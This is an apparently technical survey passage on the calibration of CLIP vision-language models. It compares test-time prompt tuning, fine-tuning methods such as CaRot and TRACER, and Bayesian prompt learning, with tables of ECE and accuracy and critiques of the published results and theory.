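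The extra spacing can be very small. With ResNet-50 on Caltech101, the prompt "a {class}" has an average nearest-neighbour angle of 36.8 degrees, an ECE of 5.66% and an accuracy of 83.2%. After tuning with A-TPT, the angle is 37.2 degrees, the ECE is 2.23% and the accuracy is 86.6%. An increase of about 1% in the angle seems too small to explain the drop in ECE, so the new prompt must differ in other ways that affect calibration.

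### More classes than dimensions

One argument for A-TPT is that class embeddings cannot all be orthogonal when there are more classes than dimensions. ViT-B/16 embeddings have 512 dimensions, so at most 512 of them can be mutually orthogonal, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

Although 1,000 vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another in 512 dimensions, they can come very close. Take the 512 coordinate axes and add 488 rows of a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are at right angles to one another. Scaled to length one, each row has a cosine of ±0.044 with every axis, so all 1,000 vectors are at least 87 degrees apart. If the embeddings of ImageNet's class names are anywhere near as crowded as Caltech101's, the text encoder and the use of a single tuning step on a short prompt limit their spacing much more than the number of dimensions does.

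The results don't support the argument either. *A-TPT* groups ImageNet with ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, which have the same 1,000 classes, and reports an average ECE of 4.27% for O-TPT and 3.36% for zero-shot CLIP. But on ImageNet alone, O-TPT is slightly better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP, at 1.96% against 2.12%. It is worse only on the two shifted sets, where Sharifdeen and colleagues also lowered $\lambda$ from 18 to 2. With ResNet-50, which has 1,024 dimensions, enough for every class, O-TPT is still worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on those two sets.

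*A-TPT* points out that the gradient of a cosine vanishes when two embeddings nearly coincide, while the gradient of an angle doesn't. This matters for near-duplicates but makes little difference for a typical pair of neighbours, because O-TPT uses the squared cosine, whose slope is steepest at 45 degrees.

### The methods in one setup

*Bridging the Confidence Gap* reruns the methods and *SoC* (2026), a successor to O-TPT that accounts for the meaning of the classes when separating them, under the same conditions. The table gives averages over the 11 datasets, in percent. The last two columns come from the rerun, which uses ViT-B/16.

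| Method | ECE, ViT-B/16 | ECE, ResNet-50 | ECE, rerun | Accuracy, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 4.43 | 5.61 | 4.33 | 63.95 |
| TPT | 11.6 | 11.7 | 11.30 | 65.19 |
| C-TPT | 5.13 | 6.20 | 5.23 | 64.57 |
| O-TPT | 4.23 | 5.45 | 4.77 | 64.05 |
| A-TPT | 2.61 | 2.92 | 4.33 | 64.12 |
| SoC | – | – | 4.31 | 63.95 |

In the rerun, A-TPT's advantage over O-TPT shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.4, and its ECE equals zero-shot CLIP's. The largest differences from A-TPT's published results are again on DTD and EuroSAT.

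TPT's gain in accuracy mostly disappears too. C-TPT keeps half of it, O-TPT and A-TPT keep less than a sixth, and SoC keeps none. On average, SoC has the same accuracy and calibration as the untuned prompt.

The optimiser may be part of the reason. These methods take a single step with AdamW, whose first step moves each trainable parameter by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. If the optimiser restarts for each image, a strong spreading term mainly changes the direction of the step, so less of the step goes towards lowering entropy. That would reduce both TPT's overconfidence and its gain in accuracy, even if spacing had no special connection with calibration.

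TPT takes much more computation than zero-shot CLIP, and the spreading terms add little to that. Zero-shot CLIP encodes the class names once for a whole dataset, while TPT has to encode them again for every image and compute gradients through the text encoder. On ImageNet-V2, *A-TPT* reports 1.055 seconds per batch for C-TPT, 1.064 for O-TPT and 1.058 for A-TPT. O-TPT needs about 9% more memory than the other two. If a batch is the 64 views of one image, the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2 take nearly three hours.

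### Correcting confidence without spreading the classes

CoTS, the method that *Bridging the Confidence Gap* proposes, leaves TPT's prompt alone and fits a temperature $T$ for each image. It chooses $T$ so that TPT's confidence matches zero-shot CLIP's on the selected distorted views $\Omega$:

$$T^*=\arg\min_T\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\Bigl(\max_c p^{\text{TPT}}_{i,c}(T)-\max_c p^{\text{zs}}_{i,c}\Bigr)^2.$$

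CoTS then applies this temperature to TPT's prediction for the original image. Average ECE falls to 4.28%, and accuracy stays at 65.19%. SaLS, which rescales the logits to the zero-shot range, also preserves accuracy but lowers ECE only to 9.94%. CoTS can bring back zero-shot CLIP's errors, as on Caltech101, where ECE rises from 4.36% to 6.13%.

Choi and colleagues replace the entropy loss instead. They point out that TPT sharpens the average over the views but takes its answer from the original image, and that the two predict different classes in 20.9% of cases. Their loss is the KL divergence from the averaged prediction $p_{\text{aug}}$ to the original image's prediction $p$:

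$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_c p_{\text{aug},c}\log\frac{p_{\text{aug},c}}{p_c}.$$

The loss is zero when the two predictions agree, even if both are uncertain. If the views together give the top class a probability of 60%, the loss pushes confidence towards about 60%, whereas entropy minimisation would keep raising it.

Before averaging, the method gives each view a temperature between 0.1 and 10 that depends on its confidence. Predictions for views above about 91% confidence become sharper, and the rest become softer. On ten datasets, excluding ImageNet, average ECE was 3.65%, compared with 11.67% for TPT, and accuracy rose from 64.62% to 65.71%. The KL loss alone gave an ECE of 6.18%, so the temperatures reduce calibration error substantially. Incorrect predictions became less confident after tuning, with a mean confidence of 36% on DTD.

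The comparison leaves out A-TPT, whose published results average 2.72% on the same ten datasets. A-TPT averages 4.52% on them in the rerun, so which method is better calibrated depends on which A-TPT figures one uses.

The new KL loss also spread the text embeddings apart, though it has no term for this. On DTD, their dispersion was 0.32 with TPT, 0.47 with O-TPT and 0.50 with the KL loss. High dispersion may therefore be partly a sign that tuning hasn't distorted the prompt, as well as a cause of better calibration.

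### Starting prompts and missing labels

One gradient step can't change the prompt much, so the starting prompt matters. Yoon and colleagues tried several starting prompts with ViT-B/16. The table shows the average ECE over the 11 datasets, in percent.

| Starting prompt | No tuning | TPT | C-TPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a" | 4.43 | 11.6 | 5.13 |
| "an example of" | 5.05 | 10.9 | 4.85 |
| "a photo of the cool" | 4.94 | 12.1 | 7.34 |
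| Four prompts, logits averaged | 5.82 | 9.91 | 4.62 |
| CoOp, trained on ImageNet | 5.25 | 18.1 | 9.75 |
| CoCoOp, trained on ImageNet | 4.20 | 4.35 | 3.68 |

C-TPT's calibration error is about 2 points higher with the word "cool" than with "a photo of a", though the two prompts differ by only half a point before tuning. TPT harms calibration most when it starts from CoOp's prompt and hardly at all when it starts from CoCoOp's. With CoOp's prompt on the ten datasets other than ImageNet, O-TPT had an ECE of 7.91%, the KL loss 4.63% and A-TPT 3.63%. That prompt has an ECE of about 5.6% without test-time tuning, so O-TPT still left it worse calibrated. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) focuses on the starting prompt. According to Choi and colleagues, its method searches for a starting prompt in a flat region of the loss, where small changes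 to the prompt have little effect.

None of these methods uses labels for the test image, but Yoon and colleagues chose the weight of the spreading term, $\lambda=50$, after looking at accuracy and ECE on labelled validation sets. All three spreading methods use a smaller weight for the shifted ImageNet datasets: 20 instead of 50 for C-TPT, 2 instead of 18 for O-TPT, and 10 instead of 80 for A-TPT. Someone with unlabelled images of an unfamiliar kind would have to guess which weight to use, and couldn't measure whether the guess had improved calibration.

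## Fine-tuning the whole model on ImageNet

Someone with a large labelled dataset can update CLIP's encoders instead of training only a prompt or an adapter. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet in several ways and measured its calibration under covariate shift. Standard fine-tuning raised the average ECE on shifted images from 7.36% to 21.86%. The paper's own method, CaRot, kept it to 7.91%.

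This experiment fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for ten epochs on all of ImageNet, about 1.3 million images, whereas the few-shot tests use 16,000. It then tested the model on the four usual shifted datasets and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

### Four ways to fine-tune

Standard fine-tuning puts a linear classifier on top of the image encoder and trains both with cross-entropy. The classifier's weights start as the zero-shot text embeddings, and the text encoder is not used after that.

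LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) starts from a classifier with random weights. It trains only the classifier for five epochs, then the classifier and the image encoder together for five more. Training the classifier first is meant to keep a random classifier from distorting the encoder's features. The theory behind LP-FT predicts that fine-tuning changes the features of images similar to the training data more than those of images from a shifted distribution. Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) found the opposite for CLIP in *Lipsum-FT*, so any benefit from LP-FT may have another cause.

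FLYP (fine-tune like you pretrain) updates both encoders with the same contrastive loss used to pretrain CLIP. It turns each image's class name into a caption using one of 80 templates.

Lipsum-FT is standard fine-tuning with a penalty. It draws $M$ random strings of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_M$ from CLIP's vocabulary and penalises changes in how well the image matches them:

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\psi(t_m)\cdot\phi(x)-\psi(t_m)\cdot\phi_{\text{zs}}(x)\bigr)^2.$$

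Here $\phi$ is the image encoder during training, $\phi_{\text{zs}}$ is the original one, and $\psi$ is the frozen text encoder. The penalty is zero if the image is as similar to every random text as it was before training. DOR also uses text unrelated to the task, but it keeps text embeddings close to their original values, while Lipsum-FT constrains the image embeddings.

### More accurate but worse calibrated

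The table gives results with ViT-B/16, in percent. The figures for shifted images are averages over the five datasets.

| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 5.70 | 58.4 | 7.36 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.5 | 8.84 | 57.5 | 21.86 |
| FLYP | 82.7 | 6.35 | 59.4 | 18.36 |
| LP-FT | 82.5 | 5.05 | 59.9 | 14.68 |
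| Lipsum-FT | 83.3 | 3.84 | 61.0 | 9.14 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 4.70 | 62.6 | 7.91 |

FLYP, LP-FT and Lipsum-FT are all more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the shifted images but worse calibrated. A loss of accuracy therefore can't explain their higher ECE, although it explained much of CoOp's calibration error on novel classes. Standard fine-tuning lost less than one point of accuracy while its ECE rose by 14.5 points, so nearly all of the increase must come from higher confidence.

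Fine-tuning can worsen calibration even when it improves accuracy. The clearest example is ImageNet-Sketch, where standard fine-tuning raised accuracy from 48.3% to 49.1% but raised ECE from 8.50% to 25.44%. On ImageNet-V2, whose photographs resemble the training images, accuracy rose by almost 10 points, and ECE still rose from 5.48% to 14.68%.

If almost all of the calibration error after standard fine-tuning is overconfidence, mean confidence was about 90% on ImageNet and 79% on the shifted images. Confidence would then have fallen by 11 points while accuracy fell by 24, so the model became less certain on unfamiliar images, but by less than half as much as it should have.

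Calibration on ImageNet poorly predicts calibration under distribution shift. LP-FT has a lower ECE than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but twice zero-shot CLIP's ECE on the shifted datasets.

Nam and colleagues had found the same pattern on ImageNet and DomainNet. For DomainNet, they trained on photographs and tested on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches of the same objects. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over four shifted datasets for each benchmark. Distillation here means adding a loss that keeps the model's predictions close to those of frozen zero-shot CLIP. CAR-FT does something similar with predictions about an image's context, such as whether it is a photo or a drawing.

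| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet, shifted | DomainNet photographs | DomainNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 1.9 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 3.4 | 13.4 | 2.4 | 15.8 |
| CAR-FT | 2.6 | 11.2 | 1.8 | 14.4 |
| Distillation | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.6 | 11.1 |
| Lipsum-FT | 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.7 | 8.1 |

On DomainNet, standard fine-tuning slightly improved calibration on photographs, so a test on photographs alone would not have shown that calibration worsened on the other domains. Distillation and Lipsum-FT both come close to perfect calibration on the training domain. They also remove more than a third of the calibration error that standard fine-tuning adds on the other domains, but neither reaches the zero-shot level there.

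### The bound behind CaRot

Oh and colleagues derive CaRot from a theorem about a predictor $h$ that outputs a probability between 0 and 1 in a two-class problem. Its calibration error $\varepsilon(h)$ is the average squared difference between $h$ and an ideally calibrated predictor. The theorem states that, with high probability,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}(h)\le\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)+\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde\Sigma)}+\Delta+\text{sampling error}.$$

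The first term on the right is the calibration error on the training domain. In the second, $d$ is the number of features, $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, each normalized to mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of that matrix. $\Delta$ is the combined error of the best single predictor on both domains, and the sampling error shrinks as the training set grows. A second version of the theorem has the same right side, but its left side is the squared classification error plus a term for how sharp the predictions are.

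The smallest singular value is near zero when some features nearly duplicate one another. Two predictors can then agree on the training images but disagree on shifted ones, where those features no longer match. The theorem thus suggests training for both good calibration on the training domain and features that don't duplicate one another.

It makes three assumptions about the predictor and the features.

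- The predictor is additive, meaning that $h(x)=\sum_i h_i(x_i)$, with a separate function for each feature. Oh and colleagues say that a linear classifier satisfies this. Its logits do, but the theorem is about probabilities, and the softmax of a sum is not a sum.
- Each feature has the same distribution in both domains, and only the combinations of features change. A feature that responds to colour would violate this for sketches.
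- Every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution. Oh and colleagues concede that neural networks don't guarantee this, and point to results showing that infinitely wide networks behave as Gaussian processes. Those results describe how a network's output varies over random weights. The theorem needs the features of one trained network to be normal across images, which is a different matter.

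A more basic problem is that the bound is so large that it holds for every predictor, however badly calibrated, and would hold even if all three assumptions were false. Scaling every feature to variance 1 puts ones on the diagonal of $\tilde\Sigma$, so its $d$ singular values average 1 and the smallest can't exceed 1. The term $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is therefore at least $d$, which is 512 for ViT-B/16. The left side of the inequality is an average of squared differences between probabilities, so it can't exceed 1.

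The proof becomes uninformative when it replaces the amount by which two predictors' disagreement differs between the domains, which is at most 1, with the ratio of the two disagreements, which is at least 1 when they disagree more in the shifted domain. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound "seems quite loose" in high dimensions and rely on experiments to support it.

Their first experiment uses simulated data with 1,000 normally distributed features. They trained 111 small networks with different amounts of regularisation and found that a combination of $1/\sigma_{\min}$ and ECE on the training domain correlated strongly with ECE and squared error under shift. In the best runs, ECE under shift was 24.8% with no regularisation, 17.8% with a term that spreads the features, 17.2% with self-distillation and 16.0% with both. These results support the two aims as rules of thumb but don't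 test the inequality, and the correlation could arise because stronger regularisation improves all the measures at once.

### CaRot's three parts

CaRot's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}+\lambda_{\text{OC}}\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2+\lambda_{\text{SD}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}},$$

with $\lambda_{\text{OC}}=0.2$ and $\lambda_{\text{SD}}=1.5$. The first part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$, is the contrastive loss that FLYP uses.

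The second part is a penalty on $W$, the matrix at the end of the image encoder that projects its features into the space shared with text. The penalty is zero when the columns of $W$ are orthonormal. O-TPT's penalty has the same form but applies to text embeddings. Here it is meant to keep the projection from collapsing several directions into one, and so to raise the smallest singular value. It does this only indirectly, because the features entering the projection may already be strongly correlated.

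The third part is self-distillation. CaRot keeps a second copy of the model, the teacher, whose weights $\psi$ follow the weights $\theta$ of the model in training:

$$\psi\leftarrow\alpha\psi+(1-\alpha)\theta.$$

Both start as the original CLIP. The teacher updates every 500 steps, and $\alpha$ rises to 0.9 early in training. For each batch, the teacher computes how well every image matches every caption, and the model learns to reproduce those probabilities:

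$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(\tilde q_i^{\,I}\,\|\,q_i^{\,I}\bigr)+\text{KL}\bigl(\tilde q_i^{\,T}\,\|\,q_i^{\,T}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

$\tilde q_i^{\,I}$ and $q_i^{\,I}$ are the teacher's and the model's probabilities over captions for image $i$, and $\tilde q_i^{\,T}$ and $q_i^{\,T}$ are their probabilities over images for caption $i$. Suppose that for a photograph of a husky, the teacher assigns 70% to "husky" and 25% to "malamute". The contrastive loss alone would push the model's probability for "husky" towards 100%, while the distillation term pulls it back towards 70%. For an easy image, where the teacher assigns 99% to the correct caption, the distillation term makes almost no such correction.

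### Which part calibrates the model?

Oh and colleagues trained CLIP with every combination of the parts. Results are in percent.

| Main loss | Added terms | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 8.84 | 57.5 | 21.86 |
| Cross-entropy | Orthogonality | 8.74 | 59.1 | 20.51 |
| Cross-entropy | Self-distillation | 6.01 | 60.7 | 16.98 |
| Cross-entropy | Both | 6.34 | 60.1 | 17.62 |
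| Contrastive | None | 6.35 | 59.4 | 18.36 |
| Contrastive | Orthogonality | 6.51 | 59.5 | 18.03 |
| Contrastive | Self-distillation | 5.23 | 62.3 | 7.72 |
| Contrastive | Both (CaRot) | 4.70 | 62.6 | 7.91 |

Self-distillation accounts for almost all of the improvement. With the contrastive loss, it cut ECE on shifted images by 10.6 points and raised accuracy by 2.9, so at least 7 points of the ECE reduction must come from confidence that better matches accuracy. With cross-entropy, it cut ECE by only 4.9 points. The ablation doesn't show why self-distillation works so much better with the contrastive loss.

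Adding orthogonality to self-distillation hardly changes calibration. It lowered ECE by half a point on ImageNet and raised it slightly on the shifted images. Either change could be due to chance, because Oh and colleagues didn't repeat their ImageNet runs, which take a lot of computing. They also tried directly rewarding a larger smallest singular value, which gave an ECE of 7.70% on the shifted images, almost the same as self-distillation alone.

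The orthogonality term raised the small singular values of CLIP's image features, as intended, but calibration under distribution shift barely changed, which fits the theory poorly. CaRot's success is therefore evidence for self-distillation, but it provides little evidence about the theorem.

A comparison with label smoothing also suggests that calibration on the training domain is not the deciding factor in calibration under shift. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct label slightly below 100%, by the same amount for every image. When it replaced self-distillation, ECE was almost the same on ImageNet (4.75% against CaRot's 4.70%) but much higher on the shifted images (12.62% against 7.91%). Oh and colleagues argue that self-distillation does better because the teacher's targets depend on how hard each image is. CaRot was also 3 points more accurate under shift, which may account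 for much of the difference in ECE there.

The weight on self-distillation matters a great deal:

| $\lambda_{\text{SD}}$ | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.51 | 18.03 |
| 0.5 | 4.82 | 13.77 |
| 1.0 | 3.88 | 9.97 |
| 1.5 | 4.70 | 7.91 |
| 2.0 | 6.34 | 7.81 |

Between 1.0 and 2.0, calibration gets worse on ImageNet and better under distribution shift. The most likely explanation is that self-distillation keeps lowering confidence, which would make the model underconfident on ImageNet but less overconfident on harder images. Results on the individual datasets are consistent with this: ECE keeps falling on ImageNet-A, from 16.40% to 10.30%, but rises from 4.05% to 7.85% on ImageNet-R, where the model is right more than three quarters of the time.

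The result therefore depends on how the weight is chosen. Oh and colleagues say they chose 1.5 for its effect on the smallest singular value. Choosing the weight with the lowest ECE on ImageNet would have led to 1.0 and an ECE of 9.97% under shift, slightly worse than Lipsum-FT.

### CaRot against zero-shot CLIP

CaRot is the most accurate and best calibrated of the fine-tuned models under shift. It also does best on ImageNet-C, the set of artificially corrupted images, with larger gains on broad changes such as fog and brightness than on fine ones such as JPEG compression. But its average ECE on the five natural shifts is still half a point higher than zero-shot CLIP's.

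The real gap may be wider, because Oh and colleagues report unusually high calibration errors for zero-shot CLIP, averaging 7.3% on the four usual shifted datasets. Nam and colleagues found 4.6% on the same four with the same encoder, and Wang, Li and Wei found 4.79%. Oh and colleagues and Nam and colleagues report similar zero-shot accuracies, so the difference between their errors must come mainly from the confidences, perhaps because each group combines its prompt templates differently. CaRot's ECE on these four datasets is 7.2%, about the same as Oh and colleagues' zero-shot figure but well above the other two.

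The result also depends on the size of the image encoder. With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, zero-shot CLIP has a shifted ECE of 7.11% and CaRot 7.37%, and CaRot is 3 points more accurate. FLYP's shifted ECE is 14.70%. The values for standard fine-tuning and LP-FT are 20.36% and 25.21%, but they are swapped between two tables in the paper, so it is unclear which belongs to which method.

With ResNet-50, CaRot is much worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP. Oh and colleagues report a shifted ECE of 17.14% for CaRot and 9.55% for zero-shot CLIP, while CaRot's accuracy is only 0.2 points higher. Someone who expects shifted images would gain little from fine-tuning this encoder. The true ECE is uncertain, because the five values behind the 17.14% average 21.09%. Two of the five look like copying errors. The value for sketches is the same as the one for ImageNet-A, and the value for ObjectNet is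 the same as FLYP's overall average.

### Averaging weights and fitting a temperature

Two simpler corrections work on a model that someone has already fine-tuned. WiSE-FT averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

$$\theta=(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{zs}}+a\,\theta_{\text{ft}}.$$

With $a=0$ the average is zero-shot CLIP, and with $a=1$ it is the fine-tuned model. The average is a single network, so it needs no extra computation at test time. For temperature scaling, Oh and colleagues chose the temperature using ImageNet images. The table gives the ECE in percent, averaged over the five shifted datasets.

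| Method | Uncorrected | WiSE-FT | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 21.86 | 12.09 | 12.59 |
| LP-FT | 14.68 | 13.95 | 9.79 |
| FLYP | 18.36 | 15.30 | 12.17 |
| Lipsum-FT | 9.14 | – | 9.98 |
| CaRot | 7.91 | 7.91 | 9.31 |

WiSE-FT helps standard fine-tuning most. It raised accuracy under distribution shift from 57.5% to 62.4%, almost CaRot's level, so the accuracy gain could account for about half of the 9.8-point drop in ECE. For CaRot, it raised accuracy by 1.3 points and left ECE unchanged.

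*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these procedures change the image features. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same geometry as zero-shot CLIP's features, standard fine-tuning scored 0.40 and WiSE-FT scored 0.83. Directly averaging the features of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models gave 0.67.

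Oh and colleagues say they chose $a$ for each method to minimise ECE on ImageNet, but WiSE-FT raised FLYP's ECE there from 6.35% to 7.73%. Keeping $a=1$ would have given a lower ECE. With a different $a$, WiSE-FT might well calibrate FLYP better than the table suggests.

Temperature scaling works fairly well here for the overconfident models, unlike on novel classes. Standard fine-tuning and FLYP are overconfident on ImageNet and more so on the shifted images, so a temperature above 1 helps on both but doesn't fully correct the overconfidence under shift. For CaRot and Lipsum-FT, temperature scaling lowered ECE on ImageNet but raised it under shift. CaRot's ECE on ImageNet-A rose from 12.40% to 15.20%, as expected from a temperature below 1. This is further evidence that CaRot is underconfident on ImageNet.

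LP-FT with a temperature comes within 2 points of uncorrected CaRot in calibration error and is much simpler, though it is 2.6 points less accurate. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification? (2025)*, a broader study of image classifiers, similarly concludes that calibration methods used during training are unnecessary when one corrects the model afterwards. Its most effective strategy for a single model was adding a few images unrelated to the task to the calibration set. It also found that better calibration under shift often comes with worse calibration on the training domain, as with CaRot's stronger self-distillation.

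### A teacher that remembers the start

In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that CaRot's teacher stops being useful as training goes on. The teacher follows the model, so the two become more alike and the distillation term has less effect. They found that the gap between the predictions of such a teacher and those of the model shrinks steadily. If CaRot's teacher updates at every step instead of every 500, it collapses onto the model immediately.

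TRACER's teacher averages the model's weights over the whole of training. After step $t$ of $T$, it becomes

$$\psi_t=(1-\omega_t)\,\psi_{t-1}+\omega_t\,\theta_t,\qquad \omega_t=\frac{\kappa(\tau_t)}{\sum_{j\le t}\kappa(\tau_j)},\qquad \kappa(\tau)=\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}},$$

where $\tau_t$ is the fraction of training completed. The function $\kappa$ is U-shaped, so the beginning and end of training count most. By the last step, the first tenth of training contributes about 20% of TRACER's teacher. In CaRot's teacher, with 50 updates and $\alpha=0.9$, it contributes less than 1%.

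With ViT-B/16, TRACER lowered average ECE under shift from CaRot's 7.9% to 7.3%, about the same as zero-shot CLIP's ECE in the tests by Oh and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.1%, which is more than enough to explain the drop in ECE. With ViT-L/14, ECE under shift was almost unchanged, at 7.32% compared with 7.37%, while ECE on ImageNet rose from 3.49% to 5.07%.

The improvement with ResNet-50 may not be real. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report 18.07% for TRACER and 21.09% for CaRot, but 21.09% equals the average of the row with the apparent copying errors. If CaRot's correct figure is 17.14%, TRACER is slightly worse.

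TRACER also replaces CaRot's distillation term with four different ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new teacher. TRACER trains faster than CaRot, taking about 22 minutes per ImageNet epoch compared with 29, while standard fine-tuning takes 16.

### Beyond ImageNet

Zero-shot CLIP is a useful anchor on ImageNet because it already classifies those images well. Morelli and colleagues include CaRot in a comparison on two tasks where zero-shot CLIP does poorly, using results from an earlier paper. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, zero-shot CLIP scores 11.0 out of 100 under shift, compared with 35.6 for standard fine-tuning and 29.2 for CaRot. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of shifted images is 18.7% for zero-shot CLIP, 40.2% for standard fine-tuning and 26.8% for CaRot. CaRot also does worse than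 standard fine-tuning on the training domains. A teacher that starts as a poor classifier may hurt the model's performance, but these results could also reflect settings that suit ImageNet better. The comparison doesn't include calibration.

Full fine-tuning doesn't always produce worse-calibrated models than prompt learning. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it? (2025)* studies federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Prompt tuning was worse calibrated in this setting than in ordinary training, and methods that update the encoders gave better-calibrated models that needed little further correction.

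## Bayesian, variational and ensemble methods

WiSE-FT averages two models into one network, whereas Bayesian and ensemble methods keep several versions of a prompt, an adapter or an embedding and average their predictions. When the versions disagree about an image, the averaged prediction is less confident than the individual ones. On new classes, disagreement could therefore help separate predictions that have the same confidence, which a temperature cannot do. But most studies of Bayesian prompts measure only accuracy. The best calibration results come from BayesAdapter, which was tested only on the classes it was trained on, and BayesVLM, which mostly leaves CLIP unadapted.

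### How averaging lowers confidence

Suppose one prompt gives an image a 95% chance of being a heron and a 5% chance of being an egret, while a second gives 10% and 90%. Both predictions are confident, but their average is 52.5% for heron and 47.5% for egret. If the second prompt had given heron 90%, the average for heron would have been 92.5%.

A Bayesian method does the same with a whole distribution. It starts from a prior, which describes plausible parameter values before training, and uses the training data to turn it into a posterior $q(\theta)$. The prediction averages over the posterior, usually by drawing $K$ samples:

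$$p(c\mid x)=\int p(c\mid x,\theta)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(c\mid x,\theta_k).$$

The confidence of the averaged prediction can't exceed the average confidence of the samples, and the two are equal only if all the samples share a top class. Averaging therefore suits overconfident models. It also tends to raise accuracy, so it may worsen underconfidence, which most tuned prompts already show on the base classes.

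Averaging the probabilities from different prompts preserves much more of their disagreement than averaging the logits. Suppose one prompt scores heron 10 logits above egret and another scores egret 2 logits above heron. Averaging the probabilities gives heron 56%, but averaging the logits leaves heron 4 logits ahead, with a confidence of 98%. Averaging text embeddings works like averaging logits.

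No form of averaging helps when all the samples make the same mistake. If every prompt was trained on the same base classes and misplaces a novel class in the same way, the averaged prediction will be as confident as the individual predictions.

### ProDA's distribution over prompts

*Prompt Distribution Learning* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced ProDA, which trains 32 prompts together. Each class then has 32 text embeddings, which ProDA treats as draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$. ProDA models the embeddings rather than the prompts because embeddings of descriptions of the same class lie close together, while the prompts are widely scattered.

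The exact loss would require an integral over this distribution, so Lu and colleagues minimise an upper bound. For an image embedding $v$ of class $y$, the bound is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\tau v\cdot\mu_y}}{\sum_c e^{\tau v\cdot\mu_c+\tau^2 s_c^2/2}},$$

where $s_c^2$ is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the image's similarities to classes $c$ and $y$. The variance term raises the logits of wrong classes during training. At a logit scale of 100, a standard deviation of 0.01 adds half a logit and one of 0.03 adds 4.5, so the correct class needs a larger lead where the prompts disagree.

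Training can also reduce this term by making the prompts agree, which would remove the benefit of having many. ProDA counters this by placing the class name at the front of some prompts and in the middle or at the end of others, and by penalising similarity between the prompts' own embeddings.

At test time, ProDA classifies with the mean embeddings $\mu_c$ alone. Lu and colleagues mention sampling as an alternative but found that the mean works well and needs no extra computation. The test-time model is therefore a single classifier, and disagreement between the prompts hardly affects its confidence.

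"Prompt Distribution Learning", which introduced ProDA, tested accuracy on 12 datasets with ResNet-50, using the same classes in training and testing. With 16 images per class, ProDA reached 77.1% and CoOp 73.9%. A version that trained many prompts without the variance term reached 76.6%, so most of the gain came from having many prompts. The paper did not measure calibration or test novel classes. Later papers did both, but Ahamed and colleagues report a novel-class ECE for ProDA about twice as high as Wang and colleagues do.

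### Sampling prompts at test time

Derakhshani, Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Prompt Learning for Image-Language Model Generalization*, do average probabilities. Their method adds one random vector $r$ to all the context vectors of a prompt. A small network looks at the image and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution $q(r\mid x)$, from which the method draws $r$. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

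$$\log p(y\mid x)\ge \mathbb{E}_{q(r\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(y\mid x,r)\bigr]-\text{KL}\bigl(q(r\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\bigr).$$

This approach, called variational inference, replaces a posterior that is too hard to compute with the best approximation from a simpler family, here the normal distributions. The first term rewards prompts that classify the training images correctly. The second penalises distance from the prior, a standard normal distribution. For one coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is $(\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)/2$. It is zero at $\sigma=1$ and 1.8 at $\sigma=0.1$, so training can't remove the noise without increasing the penalty.

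The method works because training moves the distribution of $r$ far from the prior, which tends to produce poor prompts. A single $r$ drawn from the prior gave 26.6% novel-class accuracy on DTD, compared with 56.4% for a draw from the learned distribution.

Across five datasets, average novel-class accuracy was 60.8% using only the mean of the learned distribution and 64.8% when averaging over 20 samples from it. Most of the difference came from EuroSAT, and averaging over samples added 1.3 points on the other four datasets. The experiment used one random seed.

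Derakhshani and colleagues report only accuracy. Their method averaged 74.9% on novel classes over the 11 standard datasets, well above CoOp but barely above zero-shot CLIP, so it mostly avoids CoOp's loss of accuracy on these classes. On the four shifted ImageNet datasets, it averaged 60.4%, about one point above CoOp. It should be less overconfident than CoOp on novel classes because it is more accurate and averages over samples, but these results don't establish that it is.

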